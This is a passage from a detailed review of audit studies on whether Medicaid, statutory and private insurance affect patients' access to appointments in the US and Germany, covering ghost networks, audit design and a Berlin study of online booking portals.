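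| Rhodes and colleagues | New-patient primary care | 84.7% | 57.9% | 27 points | 1.5 |

Hsiang, Lukasiewicz and colleagues (2019), in *Medicaid Patients Have Greater Difficulty Scheduling Health Care Appointments*, pooled 34 audits. Medicaid callers were 1.6 times less likely than privately insured callers to get a primary care appointment and 3.3 times less likely to get one with a specialist. If these are ratios of offer rates and 85% of private callers get an appointment, about 53% of Medicaid callers would get one in primary care and 26% with a specialist. The pattern doesn't depend on one city or one research team, but the exact ratios are less certain because audits differ in how they treat clinics that take no Medicaid.

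More recent evidence from patient records shows a smaller difference. *Gaps in the Outpatient Referral Cascade for Patients With Medicaid* covers 247,187 referrals from 2022. After adjustment for age, income, health and other traits, the odds that a Medicaid patient's referral led to a scheduled appointment were 0.80 times those of a commercially insured patient. If 70% of commercial referrals led to an appointment, about 65% of Medicaid referrals would. The gap is probably smaller because these patients already had a clinician to refer them, whereas audit callers have none.

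### When Medicaid fees went up and came down

If low fees cause refusals, higher fees should produce more offers. The US government required states to raise Medicaid fees for primary care visits to Medicare's level in 2013 and 2014. *Appointment Availability after Increases in Medicaid Payments for Primary Care* (Polsky et al., 2015) compared the first round of the ten-state calls, from late 2012 and early 2013, with a second round in mid-2014. The Medicaid offer rate rose from 58.7% to 66.4%, while the private rate hardly changed. The Medicaid increase was larger in states that raised fees more, by about 1.25 percentage points for each 10% increase in fees.

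A cause common to all ten states, such as a national campaign, wouldn't produce the link with the size of the increase. The link also allows a crude estimate of how much of the gap comes from fees. Commercial plans pay roughly twice what Medicaid pays. If the link held up to a doubling of fees, Medicaid offers would rise by about 12 points, a little less than half of the 27-point gap. The estimate rests on only ten states and a long extrapolation, but it suggests that fees account for a substantial part of the gap and leave much of it unexplained.

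Polsky's comparison was not a randomised experiment. Between the two rounds, the Affordable Care Act extended coverage to millions of people and the government gave community health centres more money. Reviewing earlier work in *Cream Skimming by Health Care Providers and Inequality in Health Care Access*, Werbeck, Wübker and Ziebarth (2021) classed the result as a statistical association. They also cited two economic studies with methods better suited to showing cause, and these suggest that the higher fees did improve access.

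The federal requirement ended after 2014 and many states let fees fall again. Yet in a third round of calls in 2016, more Medicaid callers could book than in 2012, according to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute. Gotlieb, Rhodes and Candon (2021) report in *Disparities in Primary Care Wait Times in Medicaid versus Commercial Insurance* that by 2016 the increase remained statistically significant only in states that had expanded Medicaid to more adults. Perhaps practices there found it harder to do without Medicaid patients once there were more of them. Polsky's group still concluded that lower fees would make primary care harder to get, as The Rheumatologist reported. That conclusion is compatible with the 2016 results if fees are one influence among several.

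When Michigan expanded Medicaid in 2014, it required new members to see a primary care provider within 60 to 90 days of enrolling. *Primary care appointment availability for new Medicaid patients increased after Medicaid expansion* (2015) compared simulated-patient calls made before and after the expansion began. Appointment offers to Medicaid callers rose by 6 percentage points and offers to privately insured callers fell by 2, while waits stayed at one to two weeks for both. Medicaid fees were probably at the higher federal level in both rounds, so they are an unlikely explanation. The deadline may have pushed plans and practices to offer more appointments, but the study included no calls in a state without a deadline, so it cannot separate the deadline's effect from that of the expansion itself.

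Medicaid callers who were offered an appointment waited slightly longer than commercial callers. Gotlieb and colleagues combined the three rounds of calls in ten states, with more than 14,000 appointments in total, and found an average wait of 13.0 days for Medicaid callers and 11.8 for commercial callers. Waits varied so much within each group (standard deviation 17 to 19 days) that only a very large sample could reveal a difference of about one day.

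This delay is weak evidence about schedulers' motives. Medicaid callers' appointments were more often in integrated health systems (37% against 32%), where both groups waited four to six days longer than elsewhere. This difference in where they were booked explains only about a quarter of a day of the delay, but other differences between offices may add to it. Schedulers gave callers with untreated high blood pressure earlier appointments than callers who wanted a routine check-up, by 4.5 days for commercial callers and 3.6 days for Medicaid callers. Those figures are too similar to show that schedulers took one group's illness more seriously. In American primary care, insurance type seems to affect mainly whether a patient gets an appointment at all.

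### Germany, where the difference is in the wait

Germany allows a cleaner test of how payment affects access. National schedules set the fees for statutory and private patients, and insurers have no provider networks, so a scheduler can't refuse a caller because the practice lacks a contract with their plan. Practices can choose to treat only private patients, but few do.

Werbeck and colleagues had one woman telephone 991 specialist practices in 36 counties between April 2017 and May 2018. She called each practice twice, at least two weeks apart, once as a statutory patient and once as a private patient, in random order. She asked for an allergy test, a hearing test or a gastroscopy (a camera examination of the stomach). She mentioned her insurance each time without being asked, and ended the call without accepting the appointment. Because the same person made both calls, differences in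 voice could not explain the results.

The practices offered the private patient an appointment in 88% of calls and the statutory patient in 83%. These rates are inconsistent with the paper's summary table, which gives 92% for all calls combined, but its statistical models all put the gap at about 4 to 5 percentage points. The difference in waits was much larger. At the 502 practices that offered both patients a visit, the statutory patient waited an average of 24.9 weekdays, or about five weeks, and the private patient 11.6. The medians were 15 and 6 weekdays. Because these figures compare waits at the same practices, they aren't affected by the refusals that distort many American averages.

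The gap in offers is small partly because Werbeck and colleagues excluded 43 practices that see only private patients. If those practices were counted as refusing the statutory patient, and if they had offered the private patient appointments at the same rate as other practices, the gap would widen from 5 percentage points to about 9. That is still only a third of the gap in the ten-state American audit.

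Lungen and colleagues found a larger relative difference around Cologne in 2006. Statutory patients waited 26.0 working days for an allergy and lung function test, against 8.4 for private patients, and 36.7 against 11.9 for a gastroscopy. These waits differ by a factor of about three, compared with about two in the later study. The earlier study covered only one region, so this comparison doesn't show that treatment became more equal.

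To examine motive, Werbeck and colleagues compared the three examinations, which differ in how much more a private patient brings in.

| Examination | Statutory list fee | Private list fee | Private fee as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy test | €49 | €184 | 3.8 |
| Gastroscopy | €89 | €204 | 2.3 |
| Hearing test | €16 | €23 | 1.4 |

The researchers found the smallest difference in waits for hearing tests and the largest for gastroscopies, and they argue that this matches the differences in profit. Hearing tests do fit that pattern, but allergy tests, not gastroscopies, have the largest fee difference, both in euros and in proportion. Allergy tests also have the largest difference in the amounts that doctors actually claimed from two large insurers. In addition, the differences in wait did not vary significantly between the three examinations. Comparing examinations therefore adds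 only weak support to the payment explanation.

Other evidence from Germany better supports the idea that differences in payment explain the insurance gap. Werbeck and colleagues cite an earlier test of 500 hospitals, which receive the same basic payment for private and statutory patients. Only a quarter of them asked about insurance. A practice could also prefer private patients because they are healthier on average, or because it hopes to sell them further services. To reduce the influence of that hope, Halla, Kah and Sausgruber (2021), in *Testing for Ethnic Discrimination in Outpatient Health Care*, emailed 3,224 practices about complaints that usually need one visit, such as a loose filling. Private patients got an appointment in 54% of cases and statutory patients in 41%. Whether the patient's name was Turkish or German made no difference overall, so general prejudice against minorities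 is unlikely to explain the insurance gap.

Halla's invented patients wrote that they urgently needed an appointment, and among those who got one, patients with statutory insurance waited only about a third of a day longer than those with private insurance. Werbeck's caller asked for routine tests and met long delays but few refusals. A practice can postpone a routine test for a month, but it may be able to avoid an urgent request only by refusing it or not replying. The same preference for private patients could therefore lead to longer waits for statutory patients in one audit and fewer offers in the other, although the two studies also differed in specialty and in how patients made contact.

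Werbeck's co-author Ansgar Wübker and colleagues concluded in a statement distributed by the German science news service idw that higher pay is probably the main reason for the preference. That seems right if pay includes everything a practice expects to earn from a patient. Their experiment can't separate the fee for one test from the value of a healthier or wealthier patient.

### Ghost networks and the need for a comparison group

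In many audits, callers pose as only one kind of patient, so the results can show that care is hard to get but not that insurance is the reason. The clearest examples are in mental health care because insurers' directories in that field contain so many ghost listings, which are entries for clinicians whom patients can't reach or who don't take the plan's members. A directory full of these listings is called a ghost network.

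In a 2024 study, researchers posing as Medicaid members called psychiatrists and other mental health clinicians listed in the directories of the largest Medicaid managed care plans in four US cities. Only 17.8% were reachable, accepted Medicaid and could see a new patient, according to HCPLive's *Medicaid Enrollees Struggle to Receive Psychiatric Care*. On its own, the figure looks like strong evidence that clinicians avoid Medicaid.

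Commercial plans have the same problem. *Mental health ghost networks in commercial insurance plans* (Haeder and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, October 2026) reports on 5,822 calls to psychiatrists and psychologists in five states. Callers used the directories of each state's largest commercial insurer and chose the nearest listed clinician for an invented patient (LaPointe, 2026, *Ghost networks haunt mental health access, study finds*). News reports mostly gave the success rate as under a quarter, but that excludes the 61% of calls the researchers could not evaluate, usually because a machine answered. Psychiatric News' *Few Calls to Mental Health Clinicians Result in Appointment* (2026) and Ohio State University's *Having insurance doesn't mean you can get a mental health appointment* together give the rates with and without those calls.

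| Calls counted | Appointment with the listed clinician | Appointment with any clinician |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,822 calls | 9% | 12% |
| The 2,252 calls the researchers could evaluate | 24% | 31% |

The Medicaid figure of 17.8% is a share of all listed clinicians, so the closest commercial figure is 9%, not 24%. Medicaid members would appear to do worse if compared with the 24% but better if compared with the 9%. These figures don't reliably show which group does better, because the studies covered different places and years, and the 9% counts only first attempts, whereas a caller who tries again may get through. The commercial study does show that success rates can be very low under commercial insurance too.

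Directory errors affected 56% of the calls that Haeder and colleagues could evaluate. Wrong contact details were the most common error (31%), followed by the wrong specialty (22%). Error rates ranged from 45% at an insurer in New Jersey to 71% at one in Virginia. Lack of capacity, such as a clinician taking no new patients, prevented an appointment in another 22% of evaluable calls.

These results are limited because all five insurers belonged to the Blue Cross Blue Shield group. Reaching an answering machine also doesn't prove that a listing is false, since clinicians who work alone often have nobody to answer the phone. WHYY's *Delaware health insurance ‘ghost networks’ delay mental health care access* reports that Inseparable, a mental health advocacy group, commissioned the study. It also reports that Highmark, the Delaware insurer, was reviewing the methods and said it regularly checks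 its directory.

Directory errors can look like unequal treatment. Suppose, hypothetically, that 40% of a Medicaid plan's listings and 60% of a commercial plan's listings are correct, and that every correctly listed clinic offers a visit to 60% of callers regardless of insurance. An audit would find a success rate of 24% for Medicaid callers and 36% for commercial callers. The 12-point difference would come entirely from the directories. Medicaid members would still be worse off, but the remedy would be to correct their plan's directory, because retraining schedulers or raising fees would not fix the listings.

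Calling the same offices as both kinds of patient prevents directory errors from creating a gap, because a disconnected number fails for everyone. The 52-point gap in *Accessibility to Obstetric Care in South Florida Based on Insurance* comes from such calls. The researchers took names from a public doctor-rating website and dropped doctors whose contact details were wrong and could not be corrected by a web search. They had also chosen the postcodes with the most Medicaid members, so neither directory errors nor a lack of Medicaid patients nearby can explain the gap.

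One kind of failed call is hard to classify even with a comparison group. When a directory lists a clinic under a Medicaid plan but the scheduler says the clinic doesn't take it, the listing may be out of date, or the clinic may have a valid contract and be turning members away. Willamette Week's *“Ghost” Physicians Haunt Medicaid Registries in Great Number* (2026) describes how the second situation can arise. A health system that wants to join an insurer's commercial network, which pays well, may have to sign up for the insurer's Medicaid plan too, without intending to treat its members. The insurer has little reason to object, because regulators require a sufficiently large network and often don't check whether its doctors see any patients.

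The same article reports research led by Jane Zhu at Oregon Health & Science University, which found that more than one in four doctors enrolled in Medicaid treated no Medicaid patients in 2021. Among enrolled psychiatrists, the share was 43%. A third of enrolled doctors each treated more than 150 Medicaid patients. The records don't show whether the doctors who treated no Medicaid patients had refused anyone.

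To classify such a call, an auditor needs to know whether the clinic had a contract on the day of the call. Insurers' filings with regulators, which should contain that information, are also unreliable. *ACA Network Regulatory Filings Are Inaccurate, Poorly Match Provider Directories* (2025), a survey of 8,306 listings for plans on Pennsylvania's insurance marketplace, found frequent errors in the filings and mismatches between the filings and the insurers' own directories.

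## Separating insurance from the traits that come with it

Even at a clinic that has a valid contract with the plan, a scheduler who hears "I have Medicaid" may infer that the caller has a low income and perhaps a disability. The scheduler may also guess at the caller's race, since coverage differs by race. In Texas, white people make up 42% of the population but only 21% of Medicaid members (Wisniewski and Walker, 2020, *Association of Simulated Patient Race/Ethnicity With Scheduling of Primary Care Appointments*). In 2014, public insurance covered 60% of Black children in the United States and 25% of white children (Leech, Irby-Shasanmi and Mitchell, 2019, *Are you accepting new patients?*). A scheduler may also expect a Medicaid patient to miss visits, sometimes with reason. At one clinic staffed by doctors in training, insurance was the only patient trait that significantly predicted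 how many prenatal appointments women attended (*Resident Versus Attending Prenatal Care Models*).

Medicaid also brings its own rules. In *A qualitative mystery shopper study that de(codes) the experiences* (Melgoza, Ismail and colleagues, 2025), two researchers listened live as callers on Medicaid managed care plans phoned primary care offices in Los Angeles, Houston and New York. These plans generally print the name of an assigned doctor on the member's card. Some receptionists refused to give any appointment dates until the caller had switched to a doctor at their practice, while others offered a date and left the switch for later. A caller with a commercial plan that assigns no doctor would not face this obstacle, so a paired test would count it as part of the insurance gap.

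A plan's network can matter even more. *Implementation of a 3-Tier Priority System for Emergency Department Patients’ Follow-up* examined real patients whom an emergency department had referred to orthopaedic surgeons. Compared with Medicaid patients whose plan was outside the hospital's network, Medicaid patients whose plan was in the network had 3.5 times the odds of being scheduled, and patients with private or military insurance had 4.8 times the odds. The estimates are imprecise and patients were not randomised, but in-network Medicaid patients look much more like privately insured patients than like other Medicaid patients.

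### What the caller reveals and what the scheduler infers

Some of this information can reach the scheduler by accident. A caller's voice, name, address or language may suggest poverty or race before anyone mentions insurance. If these cues differ between the Medicaid caller and the commercially insured caller, the audit can't separate their effect from that of insurance. An auditor can prevent this by keeping the cues the same for both callers.

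No script can remove what a scheduler infers from the insurance itself, because the caller has to name it. A scheduler who expects Medicaid patients to miss visits will expect the same of any caller who mentions Medicaid. Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means treating a person according to a guess based on their group, and distinguish it from taste-based discrimination, which comes from dislike. An insurance audit should count both, because a real Medicaid member would face both. But a mistaken guess about missed visits and a low fee need different remedies.

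### Designs that narrow the explanation

The simplest precaution is to have each caller pose as patients with both types of insurance, as The Society Pages describes for the ten-state audit. But callers still know which patient they are playing and may sound less hopeful when they expect a refusal. Halla and colleagues used email partly to avoid this problem. For *Sorry, I'm Not Accepting New Patients*, Kugelmass (2016) had actors record their messages in advance, so the delivery could not change between calls.

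Auditors can also call only clinics that they have confirmed are in the plan's network. A recent paid claim from the clinic would be better evidence of this than the plan's directory. In the Texas audit by Haeder and colleagues, the directory was wrong about network status in 3.0% of calls to cardiologists and 3.6% of calls to endocrinologists, or roughly 5% and 6% of the calls that reached someone. Calling only confirmed clinics rules out missing contracts as an explanation, but it also leaves out clinics that never signed one.

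Comparing two Medicaid plans holds the Medicaid label, and most of what it suggests, constant. If a clinic offers visits to members of a plan that pays well but not to members of one that pays badly, general prejudice against people on Medicaid can't explain the difference. The Portland health system that dropped one Medicaid plan's members but kept its own plan's comes close to this comparison, although ownership as well as payment may explain its choice. Auditors will often struggle to find out what each plan pays, and plans also differ in their paperwork.

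*Access to Dermatological Appointments Based on Insurance Types in Hawaiʻi* held the insurer constant instead. Its private plan and Medicaid plan both came from the state's largest insurer, so unfamiliarity with the company can't explain the 61-point difference in acceptance.

In a late-disclosure call, the caller asks for the first available visit, gets a date, and only then names the insurance. If the scheduler then withdraws or moves the date, the caller's voice, the receptionist and the calendar are all the same as when the date was offered. Some callers should name a commercial plan at the same point, because schedulers also correct dates for other reasons. Suppose 30 of 100 Medicaid callers and 4 of 100 commercial callers lose their date or get a later one. The effect of naming Medicaid rather than a commercial plan at that stage is then 26 percentage points.

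Late disclosure works only where the scheduler gives a date before asking about insurance. In Arkansas, schedulers at almost half the practices asked both callers about insurance first. Clinics that ask first may well have the strictest rules about payers, so late disclosure probably understates the gap. The auditor should at least publish how many clinics asked first.

### Crossing insurance with a second trait

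A factorial design assigns insurance and another trait independently, so that every combination occurs. In a hypothetical audit, 400 clinics each receive one call, and the auditor randomly assigns the caller's insurance and language, with 100 calls for each combination.

| Share offered a visit | Commercial | Medicaid | Insurance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Spanish | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
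| Language gap | 10 points | 30 points | |

The main effect of insurance is the average of its two gaps, (20 + 40)/2 = 30 points. The main effect of language is (10 + 30)/2 = 20 points. The interaction is the difference between the two insurance gaps, 40 − 20 = 20 points, so the disadvantage of having Medicaid is 20 points larger for Spanish speakers than for English speakers.

A careless audit might compare an English-speaking caller who has commercial insurance with a Spanish-speaking caller who has Medicaid, and attribute the entire 50-point gap to insurance. Having Medicaid would lower an English speaker's result by only 20 points, and speaking Spanish would lower a commercially insured caller's result by 10. The remaining 20 points arise only when a caller both has Medicaid and speaks Spanish.

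Here the 95% interval for the main effect of insurance is 30 ± 9 points, while the interval for the interaction is 20 ± 18. Because the interaction's standard error is twice as large, detecting an interaction takes four times as many calls as detecting a main effect of the same size. Whether there is an interaction can also depend on whether the gaps are measured in percentage points or as ratios. If Medicaid lowered offer rates from 80% to 40% for English speakers and from 40% to 20% for Spanish speakers, the gaps would differ by 20 points, but the offer rate would halve in both groups.

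### Race and questions about insurance

Wisniewski and Walker tested whether schedulers use race to guess a caller's insurance status. Seven women called primary care offices in Texas, and 804 schedulers answered. The callers mentioned insurance only if a scheduler asked, and then said they were uninsured and would pay for the visit themselves.

| Caller | Asked about insurance | Offered a visit | Average wait if offered |
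|---|---|---|---|
| White | 38% | 56% | 8.6 days |
| Hispanic | 63% | 77% | 11.2 days |
| Black | 81% | 88% | 12.2 days |

Black and Hispanic callers got more offers than white callers, which the researchers had not expected. After the researchers adjusted for whether the scheduler had asked about insurance, practice traits, and the time of the call, the differences in offers shrank to about 5 points and were no longer statistically significant. The researchers suggest that schedulers suspected Black and Hispanic callers had Medicaid, asked about it, and offered a visit after learning that the callers would pay out of pocket.

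That explanation is plausible, but schedulers may instead ask about insurance because they have already decided to book a visit. A scheduler whose practice is closed to new patients has no reason to ask. The race comparison also relies on only three white, two Black and two Hispanic callers, so one unusually persuasive caller could change the result. Schedulers asked one other routine question in 29% of calls by white callers and in none of the 290 calls by Hispanic callers. A difference that large suggests that the callers ran their calls differently, not only that schedulers treated them differently.

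Leech and colleagues found less sign of such guessing. Their callers asked 205 family and children's practices across the United States about a check-up for a son. Each practice received one call with a cue that the caller was Black and one without. All the callers were Black women, but listeners had heard some of their voices as white, so the researchers could vary the name and the accent separately. Practices asked about insurance equally often with and without the cue (57%). They asked specifically about Medicaid or the children's program in only 12 of the 410 calls. The paper reports that the odds of that question were seven times as high with the cue, but its figures imply that only seven practices asked it just in the call with the cue, and one just in the call without. If the cue had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

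### Class, with the insurance held constant

Kugelmass left voicemails for 320 psychotherapists in New York. Every caller named the same private plan, and all the therapists were in its network. Each therapist heard from one Black and one white caller of the same sex and social class. The same actor voiced the middle-class and working-class versions of each caller, changing the grammar, vocabulary and accent.

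| Share of messages that led to an offer | White caller | Black caller | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle class | 28% | 17% | 11 points |
| Working class | 8% | 8% | under 1 point |

Therapists offered appointments to an average of 22.5% of callers who sounded middle class and 7.8% of those who sounded working class, although their insurance was identical. Some of the gap in Medicaid audits could therefore come from what schedulers assume about a caller's class. The size of that share is unclear, because these therapists worked alone and chose their own patients, while most audits reach receptionists. Offer rates differed by race only among middle-class callers. The working-class rate was already so low that it had little room to drop further, so this result doesn't show that therapists ignored race when a caller sounded working class.

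### Insurance and race varied together

The Longitudinal Access to Physicians Study varies insurance, race and sex at once. Student callers request an appointment for an "aunt" or "uncle" whose name suggests an ethnicity, so the caller's voice need not match the patient's profile. Portland State University's *PSU researchers identify inequities in access to primary care* reports that, before the Affordable Care Act took effect, Medicaid patients were 27% less likely than privately insured patients to be offered an appointment. Black women on Medicaid waited longest, at 80 days. In states that paid the same for Medicaid as for Medicare, Medicaid patients were only 6% less likely to get an appointment. This supports the view that payment is a major cause of the gap, since the word "Medicaid" presumably carries similar associations in those states, although they may differ in other ways.

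The same project gives a reason to distrust schedulers' explanations. *Mediators of Discrimination in Primary Care Appointment Access* (Wisniewski, Walker and colleagues, 2021) found that the stated reasons for refusals differed substantially between groups of patients. According to Portland State University, Black and Hispanic women were the most likely to be told that a doctor was taking no new patients, and white women the least likely. Because the researchers called a random sample of doctors, capacity should have been about the same for every group. Some schedulers probably say "we're full" as a polite refusal, so it doesn't prove that the calendar is full.

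Two German experiments reached different results on whether ethnicity changes how much private insurance helps patients get an offer. In Halla and colleagues' experiment, private insurance raised the offer rate by about 12 percentage points for patients with German names and 14 for those with Turkish names, so ethnicity barely changed the effect. They argue that a German practice that knows a patient's insurance also knows what it will earn, so it has little reason to use ethnicity as a proxy.

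Yemane, Veit and colleagues (2025), in *Ethnic and Social Inequalities in Access to Health Care*, emailed about 7,000 German practices and found an ethnic gap. Patients with German names got a positive reply 50.5% of the time, compared with 44.4% for Turkish names and 43.3% for Nigerian names. Patients with minority names also gained less from private insurance. If practices used ethnicity only to guess at income, private insurance should have narrowed the gap by giving them better evidence of income, so this result suggests prejudice.

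The studies covered different specialties, with dentists making up almost half of Halla's sample and none of Yemane's. Halla's team designed its test to detect an ethnic gap of at least 4.4 points. Yemane and colleagues found gaps of 3.6 and 4.3 points in firm appointment offers, which Halla's experiment could have missed. The interaction between ethnicity and insurance is harder to reconcile, because Halla and colleagues found signs of ethnic discrimination only among statutory patients, in places where practices had few competitors.

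### Calls in Spanish and Mandarin

In 2024, the callers for *Bridging language barriers* (Vargas Bustamante, Melgoza and colleagues, 2025) all posed as members of Medicaid managed care plans and phoned offices whose directory entries listed a clinician who spoke Spanish or Mandarin. The researchers compared waits at 163 offices that gave appointments to both an English speaker and a Spanish or Mandarin speaker.

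| Extra wait compared with the English call | Spanish | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 3.7 days | 14.0 days |
| Houston | 7.3 days | 2.6 days |
| New York | −2.2 days | −1.8 days |

Weighted by the number of pairs, the extra wait averages about 3 days for Spanish and 5 for Mandarin. The English call always came at least two weeks after the Spanish or Mandarin call, so changes in the calendar could have affected the difference. Spanish and Mandarin speakers also asked about seeing a clinician who spoke their language, which leaves fewer slots. Because every caller had Medicaid, the study can't show whether language matters more for Medicaid patients than for others.

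Melgoza and colleagues listened to 129 of the English and Spanish calls from this project and noted more transfers and hang-ups when the caller spoke Spanish. English calls ended in an appointment 47% of the time, and Spanish calls 29%. Some calls failed because of voicemail or wrong numbers, which have nothing to do with language. The English callers may also have had a better chance of success if they mostly called offices that had already given someone an appointment.

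An audit that records only offers and waits can miss other unequal treatment. In *Evaluating adherence to patient registration paperwork guidelines*, Hodson, Onyeaso and colleagues (2025) telephoned 85 general practices in England, where the National Health Service pays for every patient. Two callers, one with a local accent and one with a Nigerian accent, asked to register without identity documents. Practices demanded documents from both equally often, but only the caller with the Nigerian accent heard remarks such as a question about how he had got into the country.

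### Unobserved traits and Neumark's correction

In 1993, the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman showed that audits can find a false gap or miss a real one even when testers are carefully matched. They were writing about hiring, but their argument applies equally to appointments. Suppose a clinic offers a visit if a patient seems desirable enough. The scheduler judges this partly from what the tester's script reveals and partly by guessing the rest, such as whether the patient will turn up. Suppose also that these guesses are equally favourable on average for both payers, but vary twice as much for Medicaid patients.

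In the table, the guesses are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for commercial patients and 2 for Medicaid patients. A profile without a referral falls one unit below the bar, and a referral raises it to one unit above the bar.

| Profile | Commercial offers | Medicaid offers | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a referral | 16% | 31% | 15 points in favour of Medicaid |
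| With a referral | 84% | 69% | 15 points against Medicaid |

No clinic in this example applies a stricter standard to Medicaid patients or thinks less of them on average. The gap comes entirely from the difference in spread, and its direction depends on which profile the auditor chose. The same effect could hide a real preference for commercial patients.

In 2012, the economist David Neumark proposed a correction for audits that vary some trait that clinics value, here the referral. The analyst converts each offer rate into its position on a standard normal curve. The referral moves commercial patients from −1 to +1 and Medicaid patients only from −0.5 to +0.5. If a referral is worth the same to clinics for both payers, the weaker response must mean that guesses about Medicaid patients vary twice as much. Doubling the Medicaid figures makes them equal to the commercial ones and removes the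 false gap.

The correction depends on the assumption that the trait is equally valuable for both groups. A referral could violate this assumption if the Medicaid plan requires one and the commercial plan doesn't. Being free at any time of day would probably be a safer choice. An auditor who varies several traits can check the assumption, because each trait should imply the same difference in spread if it holds.

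Most insurance audits don't vary such a trait, but their results still limit how much the objection can explain. If schedulers' guesses are symmetrical and have the same average for both payers, a difference in spread alone can't put one group's offer rate below 50% and the other's above it. It therefore can't produce the offer rates of 89% and 34% that Bisgaier and Rhodes found for children's specialists. It could produce the 85% and 58% in the ten-state audit only if schedulers' guesses varied about five times as much for Medicaid patients, which seems unlikely.

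### Whether one trait can change alone

Critics of race audits question whether anyone can change race while keeping everything else the same. The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow (2016) describe race as a bundle that includes dialect, neighbourhood and class, and they recommend studying its parts separately. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that such social facts are part of what race is, so no two people can differ only in race. Leech found that a Black-sounding name made practices less likely to say they were taking new patients, while a Black accent made them more likely to ask questions before answering. These different effects show the practical difficulty, since neither cue represents race as a whole. Auditors can reply that treating callers differently because of a name or an accent is unfair in itself, however race is defined.

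This objection has less force for insurance because people do change plans. A woman who loses her job can move from a commercial plan to Medicaid within weeks and keep her name, voice, address and medical history. The question of what a clinic would have offered her under the old plan is therefore about a change that real patients go through. Medicaid is also a bundle, with its own fees, network, assigned doctor and reputation, but she acquires all of these when she enrols.

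Swapping insurance is less realistic for people far from the eligibility cutoff. A well-paid lawyer can't usually get Medicaid, so a script that mentions both would sound odd. In Germany, most employees can leave statutory insurance only if they earn above a threshold, which was €62,550 a year when Halla and colleagues wrote. An employee near that threshold could have either type of insurance, but a low-paid employee can't get the advantage that the audit measures.

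## Audits of online booking portals

A booking portal is a website or app where patients can see open appointments at many practices and book one without talking to anyone. Doctolib and Jameda are the most visited in Germany, and Zocdoc runs a similar service in the United States. In a survey of 1,000 German internet users, 38% had booked a doctor's appointment online within the past year, according to heise online's *Consumer advocates criticize Doctolib and Jameda as "not user-friendly"*. Testing a portal avoids most of the problems caused by callers' voices and accents and by receptionists' guesses, because the invented patient is little more than a few search settings. But a portal shows only the slots that practices choose to list.

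### How a portal decides what to show

The practice decides which slots the portal offers. Under an older version of Doctolib's contract, the practice manages its own calendars and edits the information that patients see. It can restrict a slot to certain visit types, existing patients, or one kind of insurance.

The patient then sets filters, but the platform decides which filters exist and which are on by default. vzbv's *Marktcheck Arztterminportale* (2025), a test by the federation of German consumer organisations, describes both German portals. Doctolib has a filter, on by default, for appointments covered by statutory insurance, but patients cannot sort the results. On Jameda, patients choose between statutory and private insurance and can sort by "relevance" or by other patients' ratings.

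The platform ranks the matching practices. According to Doctolib's help page, the order changes every hour and the company rechecks the criteria daily, but this explains very little about how the ranking works. Jameda says it considers reviews, availability and whether a practice has a free or a premium profile, but does not say how much each counts.

| Step | Who controls it | What an auditor can see |
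|---|---|---|
| Opening slots by visit type and insurance | The practice | Only the slots that result |
| Choosing filters | The patient, from the platform's options | Everything |
| Matching slots to the filter | The platform, using the practice's labels | Errors, such as a private practice in a statutory search |
| Ranking the practices | The platform, and on Jameda partly the practice's choice of profile | The order, but not the formula |
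| Questions and notices before booking | Mostly the practice | Everything up to the final click |

A long wait for statutorily insured patients therefore usually starts in the practice's calendar. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg's *Kommerzielle Terminvergabeportale* (2025), a policy brief from a consumer advice centre, also argues that the portals have made the preference for private patients visible but did not cause it. The platforms still have an interest in the outcome because practices pay them. In an undated brochure for specialists, Doctolib promises up to €5,400 in extra revenue a month and new patients who fit the practice. The promise doesn't mention insurance, so it is weak evidence that Doctolib encourages practices to favour private patients.

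### Changing only the filter

Unlike a telephone audit, a portal audit comes close to showing what one practice would offer the same patient at the same moment under either type of insurance. The auditor opens a practice's page with the filter set to statutory insurance, notes the earliest appointment, then switches the filter to private insurance and notes the earliest appointment again. Both results can come from the same calendar within seconds. The auditor doesn't contact the practice's staff, so they have no reason to become suspicious, and an auditor who stops before the final confirmation takes no appointment from a patient.

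Portal readings are also easy to repeat. In the invented telephone audit of 200 clinics, 60 favoured the commercial caller, but the auditor couldn't tell which of them had done so by chance. On a portal, the auditor can read one practice's page on 20 different days. If the private slot comes first every time, chance is no longer a plausible explanation for that practice, although the auditor couldn't tell from the readings alone what rule produces the order.

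### The Berlin audit

In *How Online Scheduling Platforms Affect Insurance-Based Disparities in Access*, Kreuzenbeck and Angerer (2026) used this method on 1,867 Doctolib listings in Berlin between 6 January and 26 February 2025. A listing is one doctor at one location, so a large practice can have several. They left out dentists and orthodontists, for whom Doctolib offers no choice of insurance.

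The researchers used two accounts with no history on the platform, one for a 42-year-old man with statutory insurance and one for a 36-year-old woman with private insurance. For each specialty, they searched under both profiles on the same day, in the same browser session where possible, and went through every page of results in order. At each listing, they selected a first consultation for new patients or, if the practice didn't offer one, a general appointment. For radiology, they chose a hand scan. They continued each booking until they could see the earliest date, then saved the page and stopped.

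The profiles differ in age and sex as well as insurance, though the researchers could have used one account and changed only its insurance. To check whether age or sex affected the results, they swapped the insurance between the profiles and reread the first 20 listings in each specialty. In every listing, the dates shown for each insurance stayed the same after the swap.

Only 492 listings offered a slot to both profiles. At these, the statutory patient waited 50.4 days on average and the private patient 22.6, a difference of 27.8 days (95% interval 23.6 to 31.9). The median waits were 37 and 7 days.

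| Specialty | Listings | Statutory wait (days) | Private wait (days) | Private slot earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthopaedics | 159 | 36.2 | 11.2 | 76% |
| Gynaecology | 103 | 57.9 | 37.9 | 45% |
| Ear, nose and throat | 75 | 50.6 | 19.9 | 60% |
| Radiology | 38 | 19.6 | 8.9 | 39% |
| Urology | 35 | 81.7 | 31.6 | 66% |
| Ophthalmology | 20 | 48.6 | 17.2 | 40% |
| Dermatology | 18 | 63.0 | 47.4 | 33% |
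| Cardiology | 14 | 174.8 | 44.1 | 79% |
| General surgery | 13 | 51.9 | 17.0 | 54% |
| Paediatrics | 12 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 0% |
| Vascular surgery | 3 | 39.7 | 51.7 | 0% |
| Neurology | 2 | 82.0 | 81.5 | 50% |

The results for the smaller specialties deserve little weight. When the researchers removed the longest 5% of waits, only five cardiology listings remained, and the cardiology gap fell from 131 days to 25 and was no longer statistically significant. The overall gap fell only to 23.1 days.

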